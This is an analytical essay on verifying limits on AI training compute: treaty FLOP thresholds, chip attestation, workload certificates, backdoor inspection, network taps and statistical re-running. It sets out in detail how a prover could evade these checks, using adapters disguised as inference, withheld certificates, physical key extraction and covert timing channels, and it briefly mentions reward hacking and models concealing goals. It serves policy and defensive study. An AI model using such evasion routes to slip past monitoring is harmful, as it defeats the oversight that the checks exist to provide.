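# Does verifying limits on AI training call for alignment expertise or security engineering?

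## What is being verified, and which kinds of expertise are compared

Compute verification means checking what someone does with AI chips, and whether it follows an agreed rule, without taking the owner's word for it. "Compute" means both the processing that AI chips do and the chips themselves as a resource. If governments or AI companies agreed to limit how large a model anyone may train, each party would want to know that the others were complying.

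It is not obvious whose expertise is needed to verify limits on AI training. Some people who work on verification came from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to find out whether they do. They came to think that nobody would solve that problem in time and turned to limiting training instead. But much of verification looks like security engineering, which means designing, attacking and hardening hardware and software against a deliberate adversary. Alignment researchers may bring something useful to this work, or they may have in effect changed profession and have a new one to learn.

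The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, is the best-known case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to hasten smarter-than-human AI, and it turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 its researchers worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealized reasoning agents, and in 2017 they shifted to a more engineering-heavy program. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in December 2020 that this program had largely failed. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it was changing course because it had even less hope that a technical solution would arrive in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken arguments about extinction more seriously than it expected. Its new top objective was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

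Most of that shift was toward persuasion. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the organization's top priority. MIRI (2025) projected spending about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that now includes most of its governance work. It still does a small amount of alignment research in-house. A separate group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, handles verification. The team lists verification mechanisms among its research topics and states that it does not focus on AI alignment research.

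People disagreed from the start about how well MIRI's existing staff suited its new work. One reader of the January update wondered whether researchers recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could move to policy and outreach, which might need quite different skills. Inside MIRI, one dissenter wanted research to stay central but to serve regulation, for example through safety standards and theory that drew on agent foundations. Neither had chip security in mind, so their remarks are only loosely relevant to verification.

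In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, that many employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, should the need arise. In September Anthropic's chief executive went further, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

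### What a verifier wants to know

Every check has a prover, the party whose chips are checked, and a verifier, the party that checks them. Under a treaty between two rival states, each state would have both roles.

Limits on AI mostly target training, which changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs a finished model to get outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. Most chips that can do one can do the other, which causes much of the difficulty in verification. If a prover fills a building with chips and says they only run inference for customers, the type of chip usually won't show whether that is true.

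Although the worry is about models, chips are easier to check. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, acknowledges that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify directly. Methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to convince another party. Chips are physical objects that take up space and use electricity, and a verifier can count them. Their supply is also concentrated. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

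MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart breaks the verifier's problem into three pieces of knowledge:

- **Where the chips are.** Inspectors can visit and count, or chips can report their own rough location.
- **What the chips are doing.** The verifier has to test the claim that a building full of chips is only running inference. It can demand logs, re-run part of the logged work on machines that both sides trust, or infer the type of work from outside signals such as power draw.
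- **What the resulting models can do.** This means evaluations, that is, structured tests of a model's abilities, plus some assurance that the model under test is the same one that the prover trained or uses.

A failure early in that list undermines what follows, since nobody can monitor a chip they have not found. Some parts are also better understood than others. People have long known how to count objects in a building, but AI evaluation is newer, and MIRI's staff write that as of 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

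The expertise needed also depends on the prover, because a more hostile prover leaves more of the work to people who know how to break systems. MIRI's staff expect a domestic company to be less adversarial than a state and less willing to break the law, so some of the heavier tools would be unnecessary for ordinary regulation. A check that would satisfy a national regulator might be worthless between the United States and China.

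### The thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement

A specific set of rules makes it easier to see what each task involves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, contains a full treaty text with commentary. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, while people kept using existing models. The team describes the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

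Those numbers are mostly in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and a training run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chip speed is measured in a separate unit, FLOP per second. Under Article IV of the draft, governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs, which further train an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

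The cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A second rule, on hardware, would require owners to place any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility, and their government would enter it on a register. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

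How do the two rules fit together? Take the smallest cluster on the register, which has barely more than 16 H100s, and ask how long it would need to reach the cap. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Real training jobs fall well short of a chip's peak speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of the peak that a job achieves is its utilization, and Scher and colleagues take 50%, which they consider realistic but optimistic. That gives:

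16 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues arrive at two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Lower-precision operations still count in full toward the cap, because the draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

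| Threshold in the draft | 16 H100s, 16-bit numbers | 16 H100s, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: reporting begins | 14.6 days | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP: cap on post-training | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: cap on any training run | 4 years | 2 years |

*All times assume 50% utilization.*

An unregistered cluster could therefore cross the reporting line in a week or two without anyone noticing, which Scher and colleagues accept. It could also break the post-training cap within a few months, which is more worrying. It could not practically exceed the main cap.

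Cheating on the main cap takes more chips. To finish 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days at the 8-bit speed, a developer would need about 390 H100s, worth some $12 million at the 2025 price. These could be split into 25 clusters of up to 16 chips, each small enough to stay off the register if it stood alone. To prevent this, the draft treats chips as one cluster if the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the owner networks them to work on a job together. The second condition outlaws this workaround over slower links too, but it does not make those links easy to detect. Judging how well a model can be trained over slow links takes expertise in building training systems, and the answer changes as the people who build them improve their methods.

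The thresholds also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a model that once took the full 10²⁴ FLOP would take a ninth as much, and the same 16 chips would finish it in about 81 days instead of two years. For this reason, the draft has governments restrict some AI research as well as training. It also lets the head of the coalition's technical body, who would need advisers, change the thresholds immediately when delay would be dangerous. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it.

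The treaty text and its commentary differ on training runs in the middle band, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. Article IV requires American and Chinese inspectors at the facility to check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and then to approve each run in writing. The commentary describes a duty to report, without approval. This difference greatly affects staffing, because a clerk can file a report, but an inspector must read training code fluently to recognize an unapproved method in someone else's code.

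Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to cap the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP) because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. If those predictions improved, the mix of skills a verifier needs would change too.

### Three kinds of expertise

Job titles in this area are loose, so it helps to look at how people spend their working week.

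An alignment researcher might train a small model to conceal a goal, then test whether a detection method catches the concealment. Others read transcripts for signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its grading instead of doing the task. Some, in MIRI's older tradition, prove theorems about idealized agents and rarely work with chips.

Machine-learning engineers train and run large models, whatever the purpose. They split models across thousands of chips, find faulty network cards that slow training, try lower-precision number formats to gain speed, and monitor chip utilization, because each percentage point lost costs money. Many could tell from power and network graphs alone that a job had stalled.

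A security engineer starts by assuming an opponent with a budget and a motive. The work may include reading firmware (the low-level software built into a device), trying to extract a secret key from a chip, or taking apart a colleague's tamper-proof box to show that it can be tampered with. The result is often a list of ways to break in. This matters, for example, because current chips were not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the private key and using it to fake the chip's location, according to MIRI's summary.

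These kinds of expertise overlap, and the overlap between alignment research and machine-learning engineering is the most likely to mislead. An alignment researcher may spend much of the week writing training code, managing chip memory, fixing data and estimating how long a run will take. These are general machine-learning engineering skills, which an engineer at an AI company who has never thought about alignment also has, usually from working at a far larger scale. So when an alignment researcher does well at a verification task, this alone is no evidence that alignment expertise helped. A fair comparison is with a company engineer of similar experience. Only what that engineer would lack should count as alignment expertise, such as a feel for how models behave under test or practice in finding abilities that a model does not readily show.

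The overlap does not extend to all alignment researchers, either. Someone who spent ten years on agent foundations may know less about training runs than a junior engineer. MIRI has had both kinds of researcher, which is one reason there is no single answer to whether alignment researchers can do this work. The Technical Governance Team's description of its own work does not clearly separate it from alignment. It excludes research on aligning AI systems but includes problems with evaluations, and in 2026 the team published a survey of reward hacking, a standard alignment topic.

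"Retraining" is just as vague, since it can mean an afternoon or several years. It is more useful to ask who could do the task now and what the others would have to learn. A machine-learning engineer, or an alignment researcher who trains models, can quickly do the calculation with the 16 chips. A security engineer or an agent-foundations theorist would first have to learn what utilization is and which values are plausible, which they could do the same day. If the prover hands over a log showing how hard its chips worked, the verifier must also decide whether the prover could have forged it. An engineer who trains models can judge whether the numbers look natural, but judging whether someone could have made the chips report false numbers requires security engineering, which most alignment researchers would have to learn nearly from scratch.

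## Hardware security and attestation by the chip

A verifier needs a reason to believe what a chip reports about itself. The main technique is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its hardware and the software it is running. Cloud companies already offer attestation to customers who want proof that the company's staff cannot read their data. Proposals for verifying limits on AI would use the same technique against a much stronger opponent, who owns the chips and the building and may have designed the chips.

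### From a factory key to a signed report

Attestation relies on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check.

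Nvidia has published few details of how its chips combine these tools. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between the driver and the chip. In outline, it goes like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia also signs a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
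2. When the chip starts, it runs a small program from read-only memory. That program loads the next piece of firmware only if the piece carries a valid signature, and each piece then checks the one after it. This is called secure boot.
3. The chip hashes the firmware and settings it has loaded, which engineers call measuring them. It mixes some of these measurements with its factory secret to derive a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key.
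4. The chip enters a protected mode in which the server's owner cannot read or alter the memory that holds the job. A protected area like this is a trusted execution environment. The H100 cannot provide one alone. It has to work with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, which comes from Intel or AMD, and the two encrypt the data that passes between them.
5. On request, the chip produces a report of 64 records, each with the hash of one component, and signs it with the attestation key.
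6. The verifier's software follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key back to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has doctored the driver to supply a false one. It then asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the hashes in the report with a list of approved values. One mismatch is enough to fail the chip.

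Nvidia supplies the keys, the signed firmware and the list of approved hashes. That might suit an American regulator, but China would be unlikely to accept an American company's word that American chips comply, and the United States would feel the same about chips from Huawei. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes one remedy, in which the parties revoke the vendor's signing key and have a verifier of their choice approve software instead.

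Even a perfect report shows only that a genuine H100 started in protected mode with approved firmware. The main processor's report adds a hash of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. Neither report shows whether the chip was then used to train a model or to answer a customer's questions.

### Certifying a job

Baker and colleagues propose to fill that gap with workload certificates. Their scheme needs secure boot on the AI chips and on the servers' main processors, so that they run only system software (firmware and an operating system) that the verifier has approved. This software supervises every job.

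Suppose a prover wants to show that a cluster only ran inference on a permitted model. When loading the job, the prover declares in a fixed format that the job is inference and specifies which memory locations or data packets hold the model's weights and the users' data. The system software compares this declaration with the code and with what happens while the job runs. It also checks any property the agreement requires, such as the model's result on a safety test. It then signs a certificate that ties the output to that code, model and data. The verifier never has to see the model, because the more sensitive tests can run inside a trusted execution environment that releases only a pass or a fail.

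Comparing the declaration with the job is the difficult part. A cheater could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that none enters from outside. The system software therefore has to examine the cluster's internal activity, where training leaves some traces. For example, the chips repeatedly pool their results across the cluster to update the weights, and the finished weights are the main output. But according to Baker and colleagues, finding a protocol that works despite deliberate disguise is still an open problem.

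A verifier could mistake training for inference by checking only whether a model's declared weights have changed. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so the verifier might hash them before and after a job and accept a claim that it was inference if the hashes match. But the hashes would also match if the developer had frozen those weights and trained a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, which is a common way to customize a model. Someone who has trained adapters would think to check what else in memory had changed.

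The prover could also run a forbidden job and withhold the certificate for it. To prevent this, the chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that nobody can reset to an earlier value. Another option is to record the chip-hours behind each certificate and compare the total with what the prover's known chips could have delivered. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running for 30 days delivers 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates add up to 600,000, then 120,000 are unaccounted for. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, that is enough for about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, over four times the cap on post-training in MIRI's draft agreement.

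A harsher option is offline licensing, in which chips lose some of their functions unless they regularly receive confirmation that the verifier has their certificates. This prevents violations as well as revealing them, but it also lets one state restrict another state's data centers. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the prover's own chips grant the licenses and the verifier only observes.

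Finally, a prover could connect supervised chips to unsupervised ones and have the unsupervised chips do the forbidden part of the work. To prevent this, each chip would need to verify that the chips connected to it were running the same protocol.

### What exists today

Customers can buy the lower layers now. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) ran its experiments on an ordinary Google Cloud machine with one H100 in protected mode. TDX is Intel's trusted execution environment for servers. Secure Boot was off, which did not matter for measuring speed, but a verifier would have to make sure that a prover could not turn it off unnoticed.

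Large training runs use thousands of chips, and attestation for connected chips is less mature. When Gu and colleagues tested the H100, their server supported protected mode for only one chip at a time. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on a Blackwell system with several chips, a customer can confirm that each chip is in protected mode and that the links are healthy, but attestation does not yet cover the software that manages those links or the tables that route data across them. This is a modest weakness for a cloud customer, but it means a verifier could not use the attestation to establish which chips are working together.

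Workload certificates exist as prototypes. The most relevant is *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which runs on an H100 and an Intel processor and certifies operations on language models, including training, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions. Training programs read records in random order from disks outside the protected area, where the owner could swap the records. An ordinary hash depends on the order of the data, so the system uses a hash that gives the same result in any order and that it can update record by record. The system slowed common operations by less than 11%.

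The prototype certifies an operation only on request, so it cannot reveal a job for which nobody requested a certificate. Baker and colleagues describe a version whose system software would supervise every job and omit no certificates, but it is still only a design.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys a wider set of ideas, including certified workloads, offline licensing, location reports, and chips that attest to which other chips they are connected to. Encrypted links could support this attestation and also limit how many chips work together. Some of these functions might need only new firmware or drivers on existing hardware. New hardware would have a long lead time, so O'Gara and colleagues argue that research has to start before any government has decided to use it.

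### How the assumptions fail

The scheme only works if nobody else has the chip's keys, the approved firmware does what it should, the chip contains only what its published design shows, and nobody has tampered with the chip since it was made. Chipmakers defend these assumptions against an attacker who controls the server's software, but mostly not against one who also has physical access to the server.

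A team from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that they placed a device between a server's main processor and its memory, and used the traffic it captured to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. An attacker with those keys can also defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI jobs outside it, because the AI chip's protection depends partly on the main processor. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice to customers, Intel kept its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD also places a different physical attack outside its threat model, although it released mitigations for that attack in December 2025.

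Stopping there is reasonable for their usual customers, since someone renting a server from Google can assume that Google will not wire a listening device into it. Nobody could assume that about a rival state with its own engineers, as much time as it likes and a strong motive. A stolen key would also keep working after the attacker had removed the device, until someone noticed the theft and revoked the key.

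Some attacks do not require physical access to the chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret of an older AMD server chip with software alone. An attacker with that secret could forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version.

Firmware flaws are routine. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include six notices about its protected virtual machines between February 2025 and August 2026. The latest concerns flaws in Intel's firmware that could let an attacker with control of the host bypass attestation checks. Google had already updated its servers, and customers needed to act only if Google had separately advised them to upgrade.

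Under an agreement to limit AI, though, the prover controls the host, and a prover who wanted to cheat would have a reason to delay the update. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so the verifier can reject reports from machines that are out of date. Shen and Qin's attack removes this defense on the AMD chip.

Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in how data moves between the main processor and the H100, which they reported to Nvidia. The chip encrypts the content of management commands but not most of the accompanying metadata, which an attacker could alter to reorder, repeat or drop commands. So even when the right software has loaded, the server's owner may still have some influence over what it does.

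Baker and colleagues doubt that current and next-generation AI chips would withstand attacks by a state. In their account, researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features, and chip firms rarely invite outside experts to attack their designs. Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security. Manufacturers can fix some firmware after sale, but generally not the hardware or the code in read-only memory. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

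### Looking for backdoors

A designer or manufacturer can also deliberately build in a weakness, called a hardware backdoor. Software checks are a poor way to find one because the software runs on the suspect chip. Read-only firmware has a similar problem, because if the first program to run is malicious, it can report a false measurement of itself.

The direct way to check a chip is to take it apart. Technicians strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout that the designer disclosed. They then work back from the layout to the circuit and look for anything that should not be there. Chip companies already use these methods to investigate failures and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometers across, so examining a whole one is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest working in parallel,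 with a separate copy of the chip for each layer, or examining only the security-critical part. The second option would be easier if chips kept all their security functions in one dedicated block, but Nvidia's chips do not.

How many chips would inspectors have to destroy? That depends on how many a cheater would need to alter. Suppose the prover has 100,000 H100s and has altered 390 of them, enough to reach the main cap in MIRI's draft within 30 days. If inspectors take apart *n* chips chosen at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is about:

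(1 − 390/100,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when *n* is about 770. At the 2025 price, those chips would be worth about $24 million, which is affordable for a treaty between major powers. However, the calculation is optimistic because it assumes inspectors will recognize an altered chip whenever they open one. The images are noisy, and Baker and colleagues expect technicians to need several copies of each layer. Combining copies gives a clear picture of the design the chips share, but it could blur out a change in only one.

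If the backdoor is part of the official design, every chip has it, so inspectors don't need a large sample. But they can match a chip to its blueprint and still miss the backdoor, because the blueprint includes it. Somebody has to read the design and recognize that an innocent-looking circuit does something else, which is much harder than comparing pictures. This review also requires the designer to disclose trade secrets to people who may work for a competitor's government.

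### Seals, enclosures and purpose-built devices

A tamper-proof chip or box resists physical attack, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens it, while a tamper-evident one only makes it impractical to interfere without leaving traces. Tamper evidence is far easier to achieve, and Baker and colleagues consider it sufficient for secure boot in declared data centers if inspectors visit at random to look for traces. Tamper-evident security cameras would help, as they do in nuclear inspections.

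Tamper evidence is useless in a data center that no inspector knows about. Constraining hidden clusters would require chips that block forbidden work and resist attempts to disable the block. O'Gara and colleagues write that such mechanisms may have to withstand attackers with a state's resources, and they treat robust anti-tamper techniques as an open challenge.

Another approach relies on separate hardware, rather than the AI chip, to do the checking. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) is a family of such proposals. Early versions emphasized a tamper-proof server that refuses to run work that breaks the rules. Later ones focus on network taps, devices that monitor the data passing between chips. Since a tap does not have to train models quickly, its designers can keep it simple and publish the whole design. Both sides could examine the same blueprint, oversee manufacture and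 take apart a random sample of the devices. Some versions could be added to chips already installed, although the strongest would need new hardware around the chip.

FlexHEG was still at the research stage when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. They list 2024 grants for it totaling $4.1 million, about the price of 130 H100s.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI systems have become good at finding software flaws, including in the software that supports attestation. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) describes a five-month review in 2025 in which Google's security engineers examined the code behind Intel's trusted execution environment. They read code by hand, wrote their own tools and used two of Google's AI products. They found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has since fixed, and listed 35 lesser weaknesses and possible improvements.

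By late 2026, AI was finding flaws that people had missed for years. In November, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) described a flaw in the open-source code that most server firmware is based on, which the company had found with an internal research model. Google's AI found the same flaw independently, and attackers can use the flaw to bypass Secure Boot, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). (UEFI is the standard for the firmware that starts a computer.) Trusted execution environments already treat the server's start-up firmware as untrustworthy, so this flaw need not break them. It is more serious for workload certificates, which depend on secure boot on both the main processor and the AI chip.

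If two companies found the flaw independently, a government with a capable model could also have found it and kept it secret. MIRI's draft would not prevent this, since it lets people keep using existing models.

Anthropic expects that the fix for a flaw could take months to reach machines in use, which is long enough for those 390 H100s to reach the draft's main cap. In the meantime, the verifier would have to either accept reports from machines with a known flaw or declare most of the other side's data centers unverified. Each fix also changes the firmware's hash, so the parties would have to agree on a new approved value every time. They could not approve updates without reviewing them, because an update is a convenient way to deliver a backdoor.

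AI also helps the defender, particularly if the code is short. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code, while some programs for isolating virtual machines have only tens of thousands. A small program is a candidate for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. This method has been too laborious for most software, but better AI provers could reduce the work. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, rather than repairing one at a time, though it does not cover hardware faults or mistakes in the specification. These considerations favor small, purpose-built verification devices over commercial AI chips, which run much larger and more complex software.

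### Who can do this work

Four of the eight tasks below require no knowledge of AI models, and only two require a lot.

| Task | Main professions | Knowledge of AI models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Create, store and revoke keys | Cryptography, chip design | None |
| Build secure boot and measurement | Firmware engineering, chip design | None |
| Build the trusted execution environment | Chip design, operating systems, formal verification | Some, to keep large jobs fast |
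| Find hardware backdoors | Chip reverse engineering, circuit design | None |
| Make enclosures tamper-evident | Hardware security, mechanical engineering | None |
| Try to break all of the above | Offensive security | Little |
| Check a declared job against the real one | Systems software, machine-learning engineering | A lot |
| Test a model inside a protected environment | Model evaluation, security engineering | A lot |

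Baker and colleagues similarly expect experience in computer security research to be especially useful, because the job is to build hardware and software that can withstand a determined opponent. They also see a role for people who know language models, distributed computing and AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues' report came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

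Even security engineers would have to adjust somewhat. Many of those Baker and colleagues interviewed pointed out that this scenario differs from their usual one, in which they can trust somebody, such as the chip's designer or the company that runs the data center. Here the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user might all be working together against the verifier.

Knowledge of models matters most in checking the declaration. Someone has to specify which regions of memory hold the weights, how weights and data should move among thousands of chips, and which harmless-looking patterns could conceal training. The adapter example is typical of what that person must know. Alignment researchers who train models may well know it, but so do machine-learning engineers at AI companies, so it does not count as alignment expertise. Baker and colleagues add that work on these problems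 often requires low-level skills, such as understanding the small programs that run directly on the chip. Many researchers in either field never work at that level, because standard software libraries handle it.

Alignment expertise matters more for the last row of the table than for the others. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined in which it tested models inside a trusted execution environment. Deciding what to test for, and whether passing is meaningful, takes experience with how models behave. Security engineers would still have to ensure that the tests ran on the right model and that nobody had altered the result.

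AI tools may make the security work easier to enter. An alignment researcher with a strong model could now find firmware flaws that once took years of training to spot. But in the review of Intel's code, experienced engineers ran the tools, and Intel's specialists provided guidance and sorted the findings. A newcomer with a list of possible flaws would still need someone who could tell which ones let a prover forge a report.

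## Proving or re-running a declared computation

A verifier who doubts a chip's reports about itself can check the chip's work instead. The prover logs what its chips computed, and a small cluster that both sides trust re-runs a few of the logged jobs. Someone still has to secure the cluster, but that is far easier than securing every AI chip in a country.

### Commit first, then sample

Suppose the prover says that a data center only answers customers' questions with a permitted model. The check would go like this:

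1. The prover records each piece of work: the prompt, the answer, the model and the settings.
2. It hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which it sends to the verifier. It can no longer change any record without changing that final hash.
3. The verifier picks some records at random.
4. The prover hands over those records, each with the hashes that link it to the final one. For a log of a billion records, that is about 30 hashes per record.
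5. The trusted machine repeats each computation and compares the results. It tells the verifier only whether they match, so the prompts and the model stay secret.

The prover has to send the final hash before it learns which records the verifier wants, because otherwise it could compute those records honestly and invent the rest.

How many records does the verifier need? If a share *f* of them is false and the verifier re-runs *n*, the chance of hitting at least one false record is:

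1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, this comes to about 95%. Smaller lies take more samples to catch. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a MIRI paper, Cankaya (2026) considers a prover who misreports 0.1% of its records. Re-running 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching the prover. Cankaya assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and records of 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the re-runs take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using 16-bit numbers at 50% utilization, a single H100 could do that in a little over two hours.

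In the formula, the number of samples needed depends on the share of records that are falsified, not on the total number of records. A treaty violation has a fixed size, so it makes up a smaller share of a bigger prover's work and takes more samples to detect. The 390 H100s that could reach the main cap in MIRI's draft within 30 days are 0.39% of a fleet of 100,000 chips, so the verifier needs about 770 samples for a 95% chance of detection, as in the search for altered chips. In a fleet of a million, it needs about 7,700. A cheater could also put a whole training run into one record, so either the records have to represent similar amounts of computation or the verifier has to sample large ones more often.

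The formula assumes that the verifier samples at random, that the log is complete and that the comparison gives the right answer. Random sampling is easy to arrange, for example by combining random numbers from both sides, but the other two conditions are much harder to ensure.

### Keeping the log complete

As with workload certificates, a cheater could leave a forbidden training run out of the declaration. The verifier therefore needs some record of activity that the prover did not write.

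Network taps, which later FlexHEG designs also use, could provide a record of a data center's traffic to check against. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes taps that timestamp, hash and sign each message on the data center's cables. The verifier receives the hashes and some routing information, while the prover keeps the contents. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the prover to enter the original message into a secure cluster for checking. A prover who has deleted or altered the message cannot produce a match.

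The prover may worry that the taps leak secrets. It can attach its own optical splitter to a tap's output, see every bit sent to the verifier, and recompute the hashes to confirm that the tap sends only those. The two sides would then not need a chip they both trust, which would be slow to arrange.

A tap is cheapest where the cables leave the building. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s serving a chatbot would produce about 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, that is under 1 gigabit per second, which an inexpensive network card can handle. For a data center with 200,000 chips, the materials for taps that can handle 100 times the estimated traffic would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the data center's cost. Similar devices already record trading traffic at the German stock exchange.

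Traffic between the chips is far heavier. Cankaya estimates that tapping it would add 0.2% to 1.5% of the data center's total cost, and expects the taps to record only a random sample. Simple splitters work only on optical fiber, and many chips in the same rack communicate over copper. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in one group, so a frontier training run could finish inside a group without its traffic crossing any tap between groups.

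Cankaya considers hidden messages, such as instructions a prover encodes in the timing of packets, the most important unknown for taps at the edge of the building. Countermeasures might limit such a channel to about 100 bits per second, though nobody has tested that estimate on real traffic. At that rate, smuggling out a 100-gigabyte model would take about 250 years. But 100 bits per second is about 12 characters per second, so the prover could leave the model in place and exchange text with it faster than most people type.

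Taps also miss whatever a chip computes between messages. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses requiring proof that the chips are busy with known work or that known data fills their memory, so that less than 5% of computation is unaccounted for. That might be enough to slow down a company at the frontier, but it would not enforce MIRI's draft, because 5% of a data center with 100,000 H100s is 5,000 chips, which could reach the main cap in under two and a half days.

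### Why honest re-runs differ

Re-running a job on a language model often gives a slightly different result even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers, and with rounding, the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they do billions of such sums in parallel, and the order varies.

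One reason is batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number in the batch depends on how busy it is. The batch size affects which small program, or kernel, the software selects for each calculation, and different kernels add numbers in different orders. This usually has no visible effect, but when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced 80 different answers.

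A verifier who demanded identical text would therefore constantly accuse honest provers, but tolerating any difference would let cheaters pass off false records as noise. Even a good test can raise false alarms when used many times. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest records, 300 samples give a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, the same as the chance of catching a prover who falsified 1% of the log. The verifier needs a much lower error rate, or a more careful second test for flagged records. If the test recognizes only half of the false records, the verifier also needs about twice as many samples.

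### Measuring how far an answer is from the expected one

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", uses the way a model picks its words to tell noise from cheating. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A single starting number, the seed, determines all the random numbers. If the prover and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so an honest prover's choice can differ from the verifier's only because of rounding.

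The verifier feeds the prover's whole answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than writing the answer again. At each position, it compares the token it would have picked with the one the prover reported:

gap = (total for the verifier's token) − (total for the prover's token)

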